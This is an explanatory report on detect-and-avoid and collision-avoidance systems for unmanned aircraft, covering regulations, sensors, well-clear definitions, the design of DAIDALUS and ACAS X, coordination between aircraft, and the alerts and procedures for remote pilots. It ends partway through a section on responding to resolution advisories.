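# Certification and human oversight of collision-avoidance systems for unmanned aircraft, in the air and over the sea

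## What is a collision-avoidance system on an unmanned aircraft, and why is one required?

A collision-avoidance system on an unmanned aircraft detects nearby aircraft, predicts whether any will come too close, and gives the remote pilot or the autopilot a maneuver to avoid them. The remote pilot controls or supervises the aircraft from a control station, usually on the ground. Specialists call the sensors, software and displays together "detect and avoid" (DAA), and reserve "collision avoidance" for the last-resort part. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency, also includes "other hazards", such as terrain and weather, in its definition of DAA. But its draft manual, quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO drafting new update of “Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems” document*, leaves most of those to existing equipment and route planning,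 and concentrates on traffic.

The need for DAA comes from the rules of the air, which presume a pilot who can look out of the window.

### The duty to see and avoid

In the United States, section 91.113 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR, *Right-of-way rules*, July 2026 text) requires "each person operating an aircraft" to keep watch, so as to see and avoid others, whenever the weather allows. This applies under both instrument flight rules, where a controller normally clears the route, and visual flight rules, where the pilot keeps clear of others by sight. When two aircraft of the same category converge at about the same height, the one on the other's right has priority. Two aircraft meeting head-on must both turn right. A pilot who must give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft "unless well clear". The regulation gives no distance for "well clear", and the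 pilot judges it by eye.

A person in a control station has the same duty but no window to look through. EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020) lists substitutes that operators have used: chase planes, observers on the ground, and airspace closed to other traffic. These work, but they have limits. A chase plane, for example, puts a pilot back in the air, which removes much of the reason for flying unmanned.

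Small drones (under 55 pounds, or 25 kg) are a partial exception. US rules generally require the operator to keep the drone in view and watch the sky around it, so a person on the ground can still see and avoid other aircraft. The operator can't do this once the drone flies beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), as it must to deliver parcels across a city or inspect a long pipeline.

European law bases the same requirement on the risk of the operation (Riedel, 2025, *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*). Operations in the lowest-risk "open" category need no specific equipment, while those in the "certified" category always need DAA. In the "specific" category between them, the operator rates how busy the airspace is by Air Risk Class (ARC), from ARC-a to ARC-d, and needs some form of DAA from ARC-b upwards. Human observers may still serve in ARC-b and ARC-c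 if they can meet the performance requirements.

Human eyesight was never a very good safeguard against collisions, even from a cockpit. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the first recorded mid-air collision happened in 1910. Two more, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, led the United States to require an independent warning system on large aircraft. Airliners still carry that system, TCAS II. DAA on an unmanned aircraft therefore replaces the pilot's eyesight, which crewed aviation had already found inadequate and backed up with equipment.

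Few accidents involving small drones have been investigated. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, counts 37 investigations of drone incidents in the United States since 2006, of which investigators attributed five to a collision with a crewed aircraft. These low numbers are only partly reassuring. Operators still needed a waiver or exemption for each kind of flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), so the record is little help in predicting the collision risk from routine BVLOS traffic.

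### Layers of protection

Katz and colleagues describe three safeguards against collision in aviation, in the order in which they act. The first is strategic. Planners design the airspace and routes so that conflicts seldom arise, for instance by having eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. The second is tactical. An air traffic controller tells aircraft to turn, climb or wait. Where no controller provides that service, pilots keep well clear of each other by sight. The third is collision avoidance, which acts mostly in the final minute before a possible impact.

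Between 1970 and 2025, the hours flown by jet transports rose eightfold, while their risk of a mid-air collision fell by a factor of nearly one hundred, to about one collision in 650 million flight hours. All the layers helped reduce the risk, as did better radar and training, so the figure does not measure the last layer's contribution alone.

On an airliner, TCAS II supplies only the last layer, collision avoidance, and the crew can still use their eyes for the second, separation. An unmanned aircraft with only the airliner's equipment would have a gap in the second layer wherever controllers do not separate all traffic. Riedel traces the modern design of DAA to that worry, especially about traffic flying under visual rules. ICAO's draft manual accordingly assigns DAA to the collision-avoidance layer and, "when appropriate", to the separation layer as well. In ICAO's rules, "avoidance of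 collision" refers to all the layers, while "collision avoidance" refers only to the last.

### Two functions in one encounter

A detect-and-avoid (DAA) system has two parts. The remain-well-clear function detects a conflict early and guides the pilot through modest changes to the flight path to prevent a collision hazard from developing. The collision-avoidance function commands a manoeuvre when a collision threatens. This command, such as "descend" or "turn left", is called a resolution advisory.

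Suppose a large unmanned aircraft is heading west at 8,000 feet on an instrument flight plan. A light aeroplane, flying under visual flight rules, climbs towards the same height from the right. The controller does not have to separate the two in this airspace. They are closing at 240 knots, or four nautical miles a minute.

At eight miles, with two minutes left, the remain-well-clear function raises an alert, and the display shows which headings would keep the aircraft clear. The light aeroplane is on the right and has priority. The remote pilot asks the controller for a right turn to pass behind it, gets approval and turns. Most encounters of this kind would end there. But suppose that the light aeroplane now turns as well, towards the new path. At two miles, with thirty seconds left, the collision-avoidance function issues a resolution advisory to descend. The remote pilot follows it at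 once and tells the controller afterwards. (The distances are illustrative; real alert times depend on the equipment and the geometry.)

The pilot's authority changes between the two stages. On an instrument flight, the remote pilot coordinates a well-clear manoeuvre with the controller. A pilot who is not in contact with a controller may manoeuvre at discretion. Under ICAO standards, a resolution advisory takes precedence over the controller's instructions. EUROCAE adds that controllers typically learn of an advisory only when the crew reports it by radio, so they may briefly be working with outdated information.

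Not every DAA system has both functions. Existing mandates for a collision-avoidance function depend on the type of operation and the aircraft's weight, and EUROCAE noted in 2020 that they did not cover most unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu, the version of TCAS II's successor built for large unmanned aircraft, has both functions.

Each function also has its own measure of failure. Remaining well clear fails when another aircraft enters a volume around the aircraft. The standards define this volume in numbers because ICAO's wording, like the American wording, is qualitative. Collision avoidance fails when there is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment. At the closing speed in the example, aircraft cover 500 feet in little more than a second. Many NMACs end without contact, but engineers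 count them because actual collisions are too rare to serve as the measure. They compare how often NMACs occur with and without the system.

### Sensors and their gaps

The system can only avoid aircraft it has detected. Engineers divide traffic into cooperative aircraft, which announce themselves electronically, and non-cooperative aircraft, which do not. The second group includes even some aircraft on international instrument flights, which, according to ICAO's draft manual, lack a working transponder "legally, illegally, or accidently".

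A transponder is a radio that replies when another station interrogates it. The reply carries the aircraft's identity and altitude, and the time it takes to arrive gives the distance. Direction is harder to measure because the equipment estimates it from small differences in the received signal. Katz and colleagues note that the errors persist from one reply to the next, so averaging does not easily remove them. Interrogation cannot detect aircraft without a transponder, such as many gliders and ultralights.

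ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast) needs no question. An aircraft with the transmitting equipment, ADS-B Out, broadcasts its satellite-derived position, altitude and velocity at least once a second, whereas a sweeping ground radar updates every 5 to 12 seconds. Anyone in range with a receiver, ADS-B In, can use the data. One drone company told GAO that its drones pick up such aircraft a few miles away. The gaps are of several kinds:

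- **Aircraft that do not transmit.** US rules exempt aircraft built without an electrical system, such as gliders and balloons, and crop dusters and some helicopters that stay low and outside the airspace where the requirement applies. Some military aircraft and sensitive government flights may also stay silent.
- **Terrain.** The signal does not pass around hills, which matters most at the low heights where small drones fly.
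- **Crowding.** Too many transmitters can saturate the frequency. For that reason the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, generally bars small drones from transmitting. A drone can therefore receive a helicopter's position while the helicopter receives nothing from the drone.
- **False data.** The broadcasts are unencrypted, and someone could imitate one. The ACAS Xu standard allows a resolution advisory based on ADS-B only after transponder interrogation or an airborne radar has confirmed the position.

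Radar, cameras and microphones can find non-cooperative aircraft. Radar measures distance well by timing the reflection of a pulse. An airborne radar adds weight and uses power, while a ground radar protects only the area around it. Cameras can see all the way around a drone, and one manufacturer told GAO that they can outperform a human observer. However, they lose their targets in cloud, and a single camera measures direction well but distance poorly. Microphones pick up the sound of engines and propellers and give a general direction. They work best in quiet, remote places and are less useful for detecting gliders and drifting balloons, which make very little noise.

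Drone companies and groups representing private pilots disagree about which of these a small drone should carry. Drone companies told GAO that ADS-B In is the most effective option for detecting aircraft that broadcast, and most of the BVLOS waivers that the FAA had granted by December 2025 rely on it. The pilots' groups want ADS-B plus a second sensor on every drone. The two sides are largely talking about different traffic. ADS-B can be excellent at detecting aircraft that transmit, but even with better reception it cannot detect a paraglider that doesn't. A second sensor could, but it would add weight, which some of those GAO interviewed consider a safety problem in itself.

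### In the loop and on the loop

Once a nearby aircraft has been detected, either a person or the drone itself can act to avoid it. At one delivery company that GAO describes, staff in an operations centre watch nearby traffic on ADS-B In and direct the drones away from it. This is called having a human in the loop, because the drone takes no avoiding action until a person acts or approves. Another company's drones steer away automatically when ADS-B or a microphone detects an aircraft. If a person supervises those flights and can intervene, there is a human on the loop.

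If the radio or satellite connection to the control station fails, known as a lost link, the aircraft no longer has even a human supervisor. *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (Diotalevi, 2026), written for the international federation of air traffic controllers, describes a warning that ICAO plans to give military pilots about this case. The detect-and-avoid (DAA) system stays active after the link fails, so the unmanned aircraft may swerve away from a fighter sent to intercept it.

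### Who makes the rules

ICAO sets international standards, which its 193 member states write into national law. The FAA regulates aviation in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) prepares and applies the EU's rules. The technical detail comes from three standards bodies. RTCA, an American organisation, publishes DO-365, the main standard for DAA on larger unmanned aircraft. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes ED-271A. sUAS News' *ED-271A Minimum Aviation System Performance Standards for Detect and Avoid Traffic* (2024) reports that this document extended an earlier standard, which covered airspace classes A to C, to all classes, A to G. ASTM International's standard sets safety thresholds without prescribing a design. According to iTeh Standards' *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements*, it covers avoiding crewed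 aircraft and leaves drone-to-drone encounters for later. Compliance with these documents is voluntary in principle, but Riedel describes it as common practice, because it makes certification much easier.

ICAO's first operating rules for remotely piloted aircraft on international flights, Part IV of Annex 6, will probably apply later than planned. ICAO adopted them in April 2024, and Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems* gave 26 November 2026 as the date from which they would apply. ICAO's technical commission has since recommended November 2030. In March 2026 the Council of the European Union's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026) supported a postponement, as Amendment 1 to Part IV. Airservices Australia's *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* (2026) lists an Amendment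 1 as of 14 May, which suggests that the postponement was adopted, although the list omits other amendments from that session. Diotalevi reports that ICAO's expert panel has finished its standards and manual for DAA. The panel has kept a DAA working group to deal with how the DAA system should depend on the control link, which is still under discussion.

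## How does the system decide what to advise?

Throughout a flight, a detect-and-avoid (DAA) system repeatedly estimates where nearby aircraft are and how they are moving, projects that motion forward, compares the result with a numerical limit, and works out which manoeuvres would help. The remain-well-clear and collision-avoidance functions often use different mathematics for these steps.

### Putting numbers on "well clear"

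The American limit for remaining well clear comes from RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022), which is revision C of DO-365. Revision D was still unfinished in June, according to an FAA status report (2026).

For en-route flight near cooperative traffic, DO-365 uses three numbers: 4,000 feet horizontally, 450 feet vertically, and 35 seconds of a quantity that engineers call modified tau. Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, in *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, write out the full test. Two aircraft stop being well clear when both of these conditions hold at the same moment:

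- **Horizontal.** The aircraft are within 4,000 feet of each other, or their modified tau is between 0 and 35 seconds and they would pass within 4,000 feet if neither changed course or speed.
- **Vertical.** Their altitudes differ by 450 feet or less.

Plain tau is the distance between two aircraft divided by their closing speed, which gives the time to a collision if they are heading straight for each other. It works badly when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 20 knots, a limit of 35 seconds would let them come within 1,200 feet. Modified tau corrects for this by building in a minimum distance:

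modified tau = (r² − D²) / (r × c)

Here r is the horizontal distance, D is the minimum distance of 4,000 feet, and c is the closing speed, the rate at which r is shrinking. The formula applies only while the aircraft are converging. With D set to zero it becomes r / c, which is plain tau. In the slow overtake, the modified version puts the limit at about 4,600 feet instead of 1,200.

Two aircraft flying head-on at the same height, each at 160 knots, close at 320 knots, or about 540 feet per second. Setting modified tau to 35 seconds gives r² − 16,000,000 = 18,900r, so r is about 19,700 feet, or 3.2 nautical miles. The pair loses well clear at that distance, 36 seconds before they would collide.

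In this example, modified tau falls from 35 seconds to zero in only 29 seconds, and it reaches zero when the aircraft are still 4,000 feet apart. Wu, Bageshwar and Euteneuer, in *An Alternative Time Metric to Modified Tau*, object that it corresponds to no physical event and does not fall steadily with time. They propose using the time until the other aircraft enters a protected zone, which is a physical event and gives a measure that falls steadily. But DO-365 uses modified tau because it took its logic from TCAS II, and systems built to DO-365 have to work alongside TCAS II.

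The 35-second value also comes from TCAS II, which uses larger thresholds at greater heights, where aircraft manoeuvre less well. DO-365 applies the largest threshold at every height. Riedel notes that this makes the algorithm simpler but may cause more nuisance alerts. While drafting the original standard, some members of RTCA's committee doubted how usable the definition would be. For traffic that reports no collision-avoidance system, the first version of EUROCAE's standard set a smaller volume, a flattened sphere reaching about 3,000 feet horizontally and 500 feet vertically.

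### Smaller volumes

A large volume is only useful if the sensors can detect traffic well before it enters. For non-cooperative aircraft, which a drone must find by radar or camera, DO-365 therefore uses a plain cylinder with a radius of 2,200 feet, extending 450 feet above and below the drone. Wu and Jack (2021), in *Detect-and-Avoid Surveillance Range Requirements for Electro-Optical/Infra-Red Sensors*, explain that a radar with enough range for a larger volume can be too heavy, power-hungry and expensive for many unmanned aircraft.

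The cylinder has no time term, so in the head-on example the aircraft would lose well clear only four seconds before a collision, instead of 36. The system alerts the pilot earlier than that, when it predicts the violation.

NASA's *Evaluation of Non-Cooperative DWC with Open-Loop and Closed Loop Simulations* (2019) compares the committee's four candidates for this volume. When neither aircraft manoeuvred, 5% of the encounters that entered the 2,200-foot cylinder became near mid-air collisions (NMACs). To stay outside the cylinder, the unmanned aircraft had to begin its manoeuvre about 1.9 nautical miles from the other aircraft. With a larger candidate, 2,500 feet with 25 seconds of modified tau, the share that became NMACs fell to 3.7%, but the manoeuvre had to begin at 2.3 nautical miles.

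Airports also need a smaller volume, because aircraft can enter the larger one while flying the normal traffic pattern. Fern, Rorie and colleagues, in *An Exploratory Evaluation of UAS Detect and Avoid Operations*, simulated landings at Santa Rosa, California, where one leg of the pattern runs about half a nautical mile from the runway. An aircraft on that leg is inside the 4,000-foot limit of an unmanned aircraft on its final approach. Later revisions of DO-365 added a terminal-area volume of 1,500 feet by 450 feet, again with no time term.

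| Situation | Horizontal limit | Vertical limit | Modified tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route, cooperative traffic | 4,000 ft | 450 ft | 35 s |
| En route, non-cooperative traffic | 2,200 ft | 450 ft | none |
| Near an airport | 1,500 ft | 450 ft | none |
| Small drones (ASTM standard) | 2,000 ft | 250 ft | none |
| Near mid-air collision, for comparison | 500 ft | 100 ft | none |

### From predictions to bands

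DO-365 states what the remain-well-clear function must achieve and leaves the algorithm to the manufacturer. Its Appendix G includes a worked example, DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems), free software from NASA.

DAIDALUS first projects the current velocities of both aircraft in straight lines and computes when, if ever, the pair would lose well clear. The time remaining sets the alert level. In the configuration that Fern and colleagues used, a corrective alert comes 55 seconds before the predicted loss, which leaves time to call the controller. A warning alert comes at 25 seconds and means the pilot should manoeuvre at once. In the head-on example, the aircraft are about 8.1 and 5.5 nautical miles apart at those times.

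The software then repeats the prediction for manoeuvres that the unmanned aircraft could make. It goes through the possible headings in small steps, simulates a turn to each at a realistic rate, and checks whether the aircraft would lose well clear within the look-ahead time. Neighbouring headings that fail the check form a "band" to avoid. NASA's documentation describes the same calculation for ground speed, vertical speed and altitude.

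The band widens as the head-on pair gets closer. If turns took no time, a pilot 8.1 miles from the other aircraft would have to turn a little over 9 degrees, left or right, to pass more than 4,000 feet from it, so the band would cover about 9 degrees on each side of the nose. At 5.5 miles it would cover about 14 degrees on each side. The required climb rate increases faster than the required turn. Climbing at 500 feet per minute from 8.1 miles gains about 460 feet before the limit, which is barely enough, while from 5.5 miles the aircraft would have to climb at almost 1,100 feet per minute.

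A band can also appear when there is no conflict on the present course. If another aircraft is flying parallel on the left, the headings towards it fail the check even though the current heading passes. With several aircraft nearby, DAIDALUS checks each one separately for alerts but computes the bands against all of them, so a heading is available only if it is clear of all of them.

When the aircraft has already lost well clear or cannot avoid doing so, DAIDALUS switches to recovery bands, which mark the manoeuvres that would regain well clear soonest while keeping some smaller separation. If no manoeuvre can preserve that separation, the software reduces it by a set factor and tries again, until it reaches the size of an NMAC. This feature was contentious because, according to RTCA, committee members worried about equipment that offered a way to "regain well clear" in place of an explicit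 collision-avoidance function. The FAA convened a safety panel to work out where such equipment would be sufficient.

DAIDALUS can also recommend a single manoeuvre, normally the open heading, speed or altitude closest to the current one. DO-365 calls this directive guidance, and calls the bands suggestive guidance because they leave the choice to the pilot.

Sensor errors make this harder, because a small error in velocity becomes a large error in predicted position a minute ahead. Version 2 of DAIDALUS takes the sensors' error estimates as input and widens its predictions to match. It makes less allowance for velocity error when the other aircraft is far away. Otherwise, as Narkawicz and colleagues explain, distant traffic would produce such a wide spread of possible positions that it would dominate the tuning of the system.

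NASA has used a computer proof assistant to prove mathematically that the core algorithms meet their specification. The proofs assume that other traffic does not manoeuvre. The software accounts for the manoeuvres of real traffic only by recalculating from the latest positions at each update.

The well-clear guidance in ACAS Xu also follows DO-365, but without a separate warning alert. EUROCAE's standard merges that alert with the collision-avoidance command, so the next alert the pilot receives after a caution is a resolution advisory.

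### TCAS II: rules and a straight line

To see why ACAS Xu works as it does, it helps to start with the system that its family is replacing. TCAS II also begins with a straight-line projection at constant speed. If the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance both fall below certain thresholds, it alerts the crew, and in urgent cases it issues a resolution advisory. Katz and colleagues give a simplified account of how it selects one:

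1. It projects a standard climb and a standard descent, and chooses the direction that leaves more vertical space at closest approach.
2. It projects each available command in that direction and chooses the weakest one that leaves enough space.

Both projections assume that the pilot does nothing for five seconds and then changes the vertical speed with a constant acceleration. In one illustration, the system has chosen "down" for a climbing aircraft and needs 400 feet of separation. Slowing the climb to 500 feet per minute or levelling off would not provide enough separation. Descending at either 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute would, so TCAS II commands the slower descent, at 1,500.

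This logic projects only one future. If the pilot takes nine seconds to respond, or the other aircraft starts to climb, the projection is wrong, and further rules determine whether to strengthen, weaken or reverse the command. Engineers added many such rules over the years. Even a small change to one can alter the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict, so each change needs a lengthy analysis. Meanwhile, traffic grew denser and nuisance alerts increased. The FAA began supporting a replacement, ACAS X, at the start of the 2010s.

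### ACAS X: a table of costs

ACAS X replaces most of the rules with a large table of numbers. For each situation, the table gives a penalty for every available advisory, and the equipment chooses the advisory with the lowest penalty. Engineers compute the table in advance, so in flight the equipment only has to look up values, which takes very little computing power.

The method treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a series of choices whose results are partly random. The model has four parts.

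**States.** A state describes the situation at one moment. For vertical advisories it consists of five quantities: the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the advisory already in force, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. That time alone represents the aircraft's horizontal positions and motion, which a climb or descent does little to change. This simplification keeps the table to a manageable size. With 20 possible values for each quantity, five quantities make 3.2 million states, and eight would make more than 25 billion.

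**Actions.** These are the advisories, including no advisory at all.

**Random outcomes.** The model gives the other aircraft random accelerations, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so it usually continues roughly as before but sometimes swerves. The pilot's delay is also random. At each step, a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of starting to respond, so most respond fairly soon but a few take much longer. The table has to work reasonably well for all of them.

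**Costs.** A collision carries a very large cost. Issuing an advisory carries a small one, as does strengthening or reversing it.

The small costs stop the system from alerting at every passing aircraft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision costs 10,000 and an advisory costs 1. If the chance of collision without an advisory is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost of not issuing one is 10. An advisory to climb that cuts the chance to 1 in 5,000 has an expected cost of 1 + 2 = 3, so the system should issue it. If the chance without an advisory is only 1 in 20,000, the expected cost is 0.5, which is less than the cost of any advisory, so the system should not issue one. Engineers choose the real values by repeated tuning. The finished table is therefore optimal only for those costs and that model of how aircraft and pilots behave.

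An actual encounter involves a chain of such choices, since the system can wait a second and decide again. To deal with the chain, the computation begins at the end, a technique that mathematicians call dynamic programming. When no time remains, the costs are obvious: the aircraft have collided or they have not. One step earlier, the cost of each advisory is:

cost of advisory = immediate cost + average, over the possible next states, of the lowest cost available there

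The average gives more weight to the more likely next states. The computer fills in that step, then works back one step at a time until it has covered the whole encounter. Each entry therefore reflects everything that might follow, including the option of changing the advisory later.

The resulting table has some features that a person writing rules might not have thought of. Katz and colleagues show a simple version with three choices: climb, descend or no advisory. When the other aircraft is some way off at almost the same height, the best choice is often to wait, because it may soon become clear whether the other aircraft will pass above or below. The table also gives no advisory in a region very close to a collision, where neither a climb nor a descent could prevent it, because an alert would add a penalty without any benefit.

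The equipment can never determine the exact state in flight, so the tracking software supplies a set of possible states, each with a probability. ACAS X looks up the cost of each advisory in every possible state, interpolating between table entries where necessary, and averages the costs, weighted by probability. It then picks the advisory with the lowest average. It may choose a descent even when a climb is best for the most likely position, if the climb would be disastrous in a less likely one. TCAS II, by contrast, works from a single best estimate. Engineers still simplify the ACAS X method by computing the table as if the state were always known exactly.

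A few rules remain as penalties that the equipment adds during lookup. One discourages descents near the ground. ACAS Xu also stops issuing resolution advisories below a cutoff height, which is 1,000 feet by default.

This approach is easier to update than TCAS II because engineers can change the costs or the model, recompute the table and load the new version. However, the table can become large because its steps must be fine enough to capture the important differences between situations. It must still fit on board, so researchers have tried to compress it with neural networks.

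### Why ACAS Xu adds turns

TCAS II commands only climbs and descents, because airliners can change height quickly without leaving their route and because the direction data from transponders was poor. TCAS III, a planned version that included turns, never entered service because the results were unsatisfactory, as Riedel recounts. ADS-B and airborne radar now give better data on horizontal position.

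Many unmanned aircraft climb slowly, so ACAS Xu uses a restricted set of vertical commands with lower rates and compensates with horizontal commands. In 20 seconds, a climb at 500 feet per minute gains about 170 feet, while a standard turn of 3 degrees per second at 160 knots moves the aircraft about 2,600 feet to the side. Wu and Jack found that an aircraft can begin a turn later than a climb or descent and still stay outside the non-cooperative cylinder.

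The horizontal logic has its own table, whose states consist of the distance and direction to the other aircraft, the angle between their headings, both speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until they lose vertical separation. The system can issue a turn, a climb or descent, or both together. Rorie and Smith call the combination a blended advisory in *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*.

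ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters that was still in development in June 2026, issues no turn commands against traffic in the area around an airport, because a large turn on final approach would disrupt controllers and the other aircraft waiting to land. Researchers have also tested commands to change speed. These helped little in the last minute before a possible collision, but they may be more useful for keeping aircraft apart earlier.

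### When both aircraft have a system

Two systems that act independently can steer their aircraft into each other. In simulations, the risk of collision is higher when both aircraft manoeuvre without coordinating than when one of them has no system and does not manoeuvre. Riedel counts the 2002 collision over Überlingen as an uncoordinated encounter because one crew followed the air traffic controller instead of its system's advisory.

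TCAS II and ACAS X coordinate in the same way, so they can work with each other. Every transponder has a unique address, and the aircraft with the lower address selects its advisory first and sends the other aircraft a restriction, such as "do not climb". If the second aircraft has ACAS X, the system adds a very large penalty to every advisory that would break the restriction, then chooses the remaining advisory with the lowest penalty. This method performs slightly worse than a joint calculation for both aircraft, but it needs much less communication and copes better when their sensors disagree.

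To separate vertically, one aircraft climbs and the other descends. For turns, the right combination depends on the geometry. Two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn right or both turn left, so that they pass on opposite sides. When one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. For crossing paths there is no obvious rule. ACAS Xu uses a second table here, which engineers compute in much the same way as the first, except that the choices are messages to send rather than manoeuvres. The leader looks up its own turn, then the restriction to transmit.

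The equipment also determines how two aircraft coordinate. Two aircraft with transponders exchange messages directly, while two with only ADS-B broadcast them. If only one has a transponder, it takes the senior role and must ignore any message from the junior aircraft, which must make a choice compatible with the senior aircraft's. ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones, does not coordinate with crewed aircraft and always gives way to them.

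### Several aircraft at once

Most encounters involve only one other aircraft. When there are more, TCAS II first finds the best advisory against each of them separately. If the advisories are all in the same direction, it issues the strongest. If one calls for a climb and another for a descent, it applies further rules.

For each possible advisory, ACAS X looks up the cost against every nearby aircraft and keeps the highest. It then chooses the advisory whose highest cost is lowest. Suppose there is an aircraft on each side. If the one on the left is farther away, a left turn has the lower worst-case cost, so the system advises it. If both are equally close, either turn could be equally bad, and the system may advise neither. This method is an approximation because each cost comes from a table that covers only one other aircraft. A table that covered three or four together would be impossibly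 large.

### The pilot in the calculation

All of these methods assume something about how quickly a person will act. TCAS II assumes a delay of exactly five seconds, and crews train to respond to a first advisory within that time. ACAS X instead assumes a range of delays. Coordination also assumes that both crews will follow the commands, since a restriction sent to the other aircraft does harm if the sender's own pilot then goes the wrong way.

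DAIDALUS's bands, by contrast, describe manoeuvres that begin immediately, and DO-365 allows for the pilot's delay by requiring alerts to come early enough. Drawing on earlier simulations and flight tests, Wu and Jack allow 8 to 10 seconds for a pilot to assess a warning alert and start to manoeuvre, and 10 to 15 seconds when the pilot must first agree the manoeuvre with a controller. They calculate that the warning alert must come at least 8 to 10 seconds before the last point at which a turn would still keep the aircraft well clear, and the corrective alert at least 25 seconds before it.

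These few seconds determine what equipment the aircraft must carry. For traffic approaching from ahead, a camera system has to detect a glider at 2.4 nautical miles and a Beechcraft B200, a twin-engined turboprop, at 3.4. Shorter ranges might well have been safe enough, since pilots in the tests still kept their distance when the corrective alert was very brief or never came, as long as the warning alert came in time. The FAA still considered such short ranges unacceptable because they would leave the pilot no time to talk to the controller.

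## What must the system show the remote pilot, and what must the pilot do?

DO-365 covers the pilot's display as well as the alerts, because the few seconds set aside for a call to the controller help only if the pilot can see that there is time for the call and knows which manoeuvre to ask for. The version in force for US equipment approval is revision C with a first amendment, which the FAA adopted on 26 February 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems*. RTCA (2025) lists revision D as the basis for the next approval standard.

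### Informative, suggestive and directive guidance

Shively and Fern, in *NASA UAS Integration Into the NAS Project Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations*, sort displays by how much of the decision they leave to the pilot. An informative display shows where the traffic is and how it is moving, and the pilot works out the manoeuvre unaided. Suggestive guidance, such as DAIDALUS's bands, narrows the choice of manoeuvres, while directive guidance gives the pilot a specific manoeuvre to fly.

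DO-365 requires at least suggestive guidance for the remain-well-clear function, a choice that NASA's simulations with pilots supported. Guidance for collision avoidance is directive. These two kinds of guidance suit the time the pilot has in each case. A minute or more before a possible collision, the pilot may have information that the algorithm lacks, such as a storm to the north or the controller's plans for other traffic, and can use it to choose among the open headings. With 25 seconds left, the pilot has little time to weigh options, and a free choice could undo the coordination with the other aircraft.

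### The alerts in order

US airworthiness rules define three levels of cockpit alert, and the FAA expects control stations to follow them too. A warning, shown in red, requires immediate awareness and an immediate response. A caution, shown in yellow or amber, requires immediate awareness and a later response. An advisory requires awareness and may require a later response.

The table shows how the alerts for en-route flight fit this scheme on an aircraft that also carries TCAS II. The first three rows follow Fern and colleagues' description of the first edition of DO-365. Revision B kept the times of 55 and 25 seconds.

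| Alert | Colour | Sound | When it comes | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Yellow | "Traffic, Monitor" | Traffic will pass close, but outside the well-clear limit | Holds altitude and watches |
| Corrective | Yellow | "Traffic, Avoid" | 55 s before losing well clear | Agrees a manoeuvre with the controller, then flies it |
| Warning | Red | "Traffic, Maneuver Now", twice | 25 s before losing well clear | Manoeuvres at once, then tells the controller |
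| Resolution advisory | Red | The command, such as "Descend, Descend" | 15 to 35 s before closest approach, depending on height | Obeys at once, then tells the controller |

The preventive alert exists mainly because instrument and visual traffic regularly pass with only 500 feet of vertical separation. In cruise, instrument traffic generally flies at whole thousands of feet and visual traffic 500 feet above or below. That separation is outside the 450-foot limit, but a small climb or descent by either aircraft would bring them within it.

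DO-365 classes the preventive alert as a caution. Williams, Mofle and Choi (2021), in *Evaluating the Preventive Alert Function for UAS Detect and Avoid Systems*, question this because an alert that requires no manoeuvre meets the definition of an advisory. In their simulation, pilots were no worse at staying well clear when the alert had a white symbol and no sound. Williams and colleagues also object to the current symbols, which are a yellow arrowhead in an empty circle for the preventive alert and the same arrowhead in a filled circle for the corrective alert. TCAS II displays do not make this distinction, and pilots in an earlier study confused the two symbols.

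The corrective alert is the earliest point at which DO-365 expects the pilot to start a manoeuvre. Its 55 seconds match a time budget that Shively and Fern drew up: about 15 seconds for the pilot to respond, 10 to talk to the controller, and 30 for the aircraft to complete the manoeuvre. A warning alert leaves no time to talk to the controller. In an earlier NASA design, a single alert covered the whole period from 70 seconds before the loss of well clear to the loss itself. Fern (2016) argues in *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability* that pilots using this design could not tell when to stop talking and turn.

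The final alert depends on the aircraft's equipment. If the aircraft has no collision-avoidance function, the warning alert is the highest, and the pilot otherwise gets only guidance on regaining well clear. With TCAS II, the pilot can receive both a warning alert and a resolution advisory, while ACAS Xu combines the two. The terms are easy to confuse because resolution advisories are also called "preventive" or "corrective". A preventive advisory forbids certain vertical speeds, and a corrective one requires a change in vertical speed.

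### Asking first, or telling afterwards

On an instrument flight, a pilot who gets a corrective alert asks the controller before manoeuvring. The controller can see traffic that the aircraft's sensors cannot detect, and may offer an alternative.

A resolution advisory reverses the order. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) gives the fullest official account of how to handle one. It expressly excludes systems for unmanned aircraft, but it is still the best guide for remote pilots because RTCA's *Operational Services and Environment Definition (OSED) for Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2023) also assumes that pilots will follow resolution advisories.

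An airline crew has five seconds to respond to a first advisory, and two and a half seconds if the system strengthens or reverses it. These limits are harder for a remote pilot to meet because the alert and the pilot's reply both have to cross the control link. That is one argument for letting the aircraft follow the advisory automatically.

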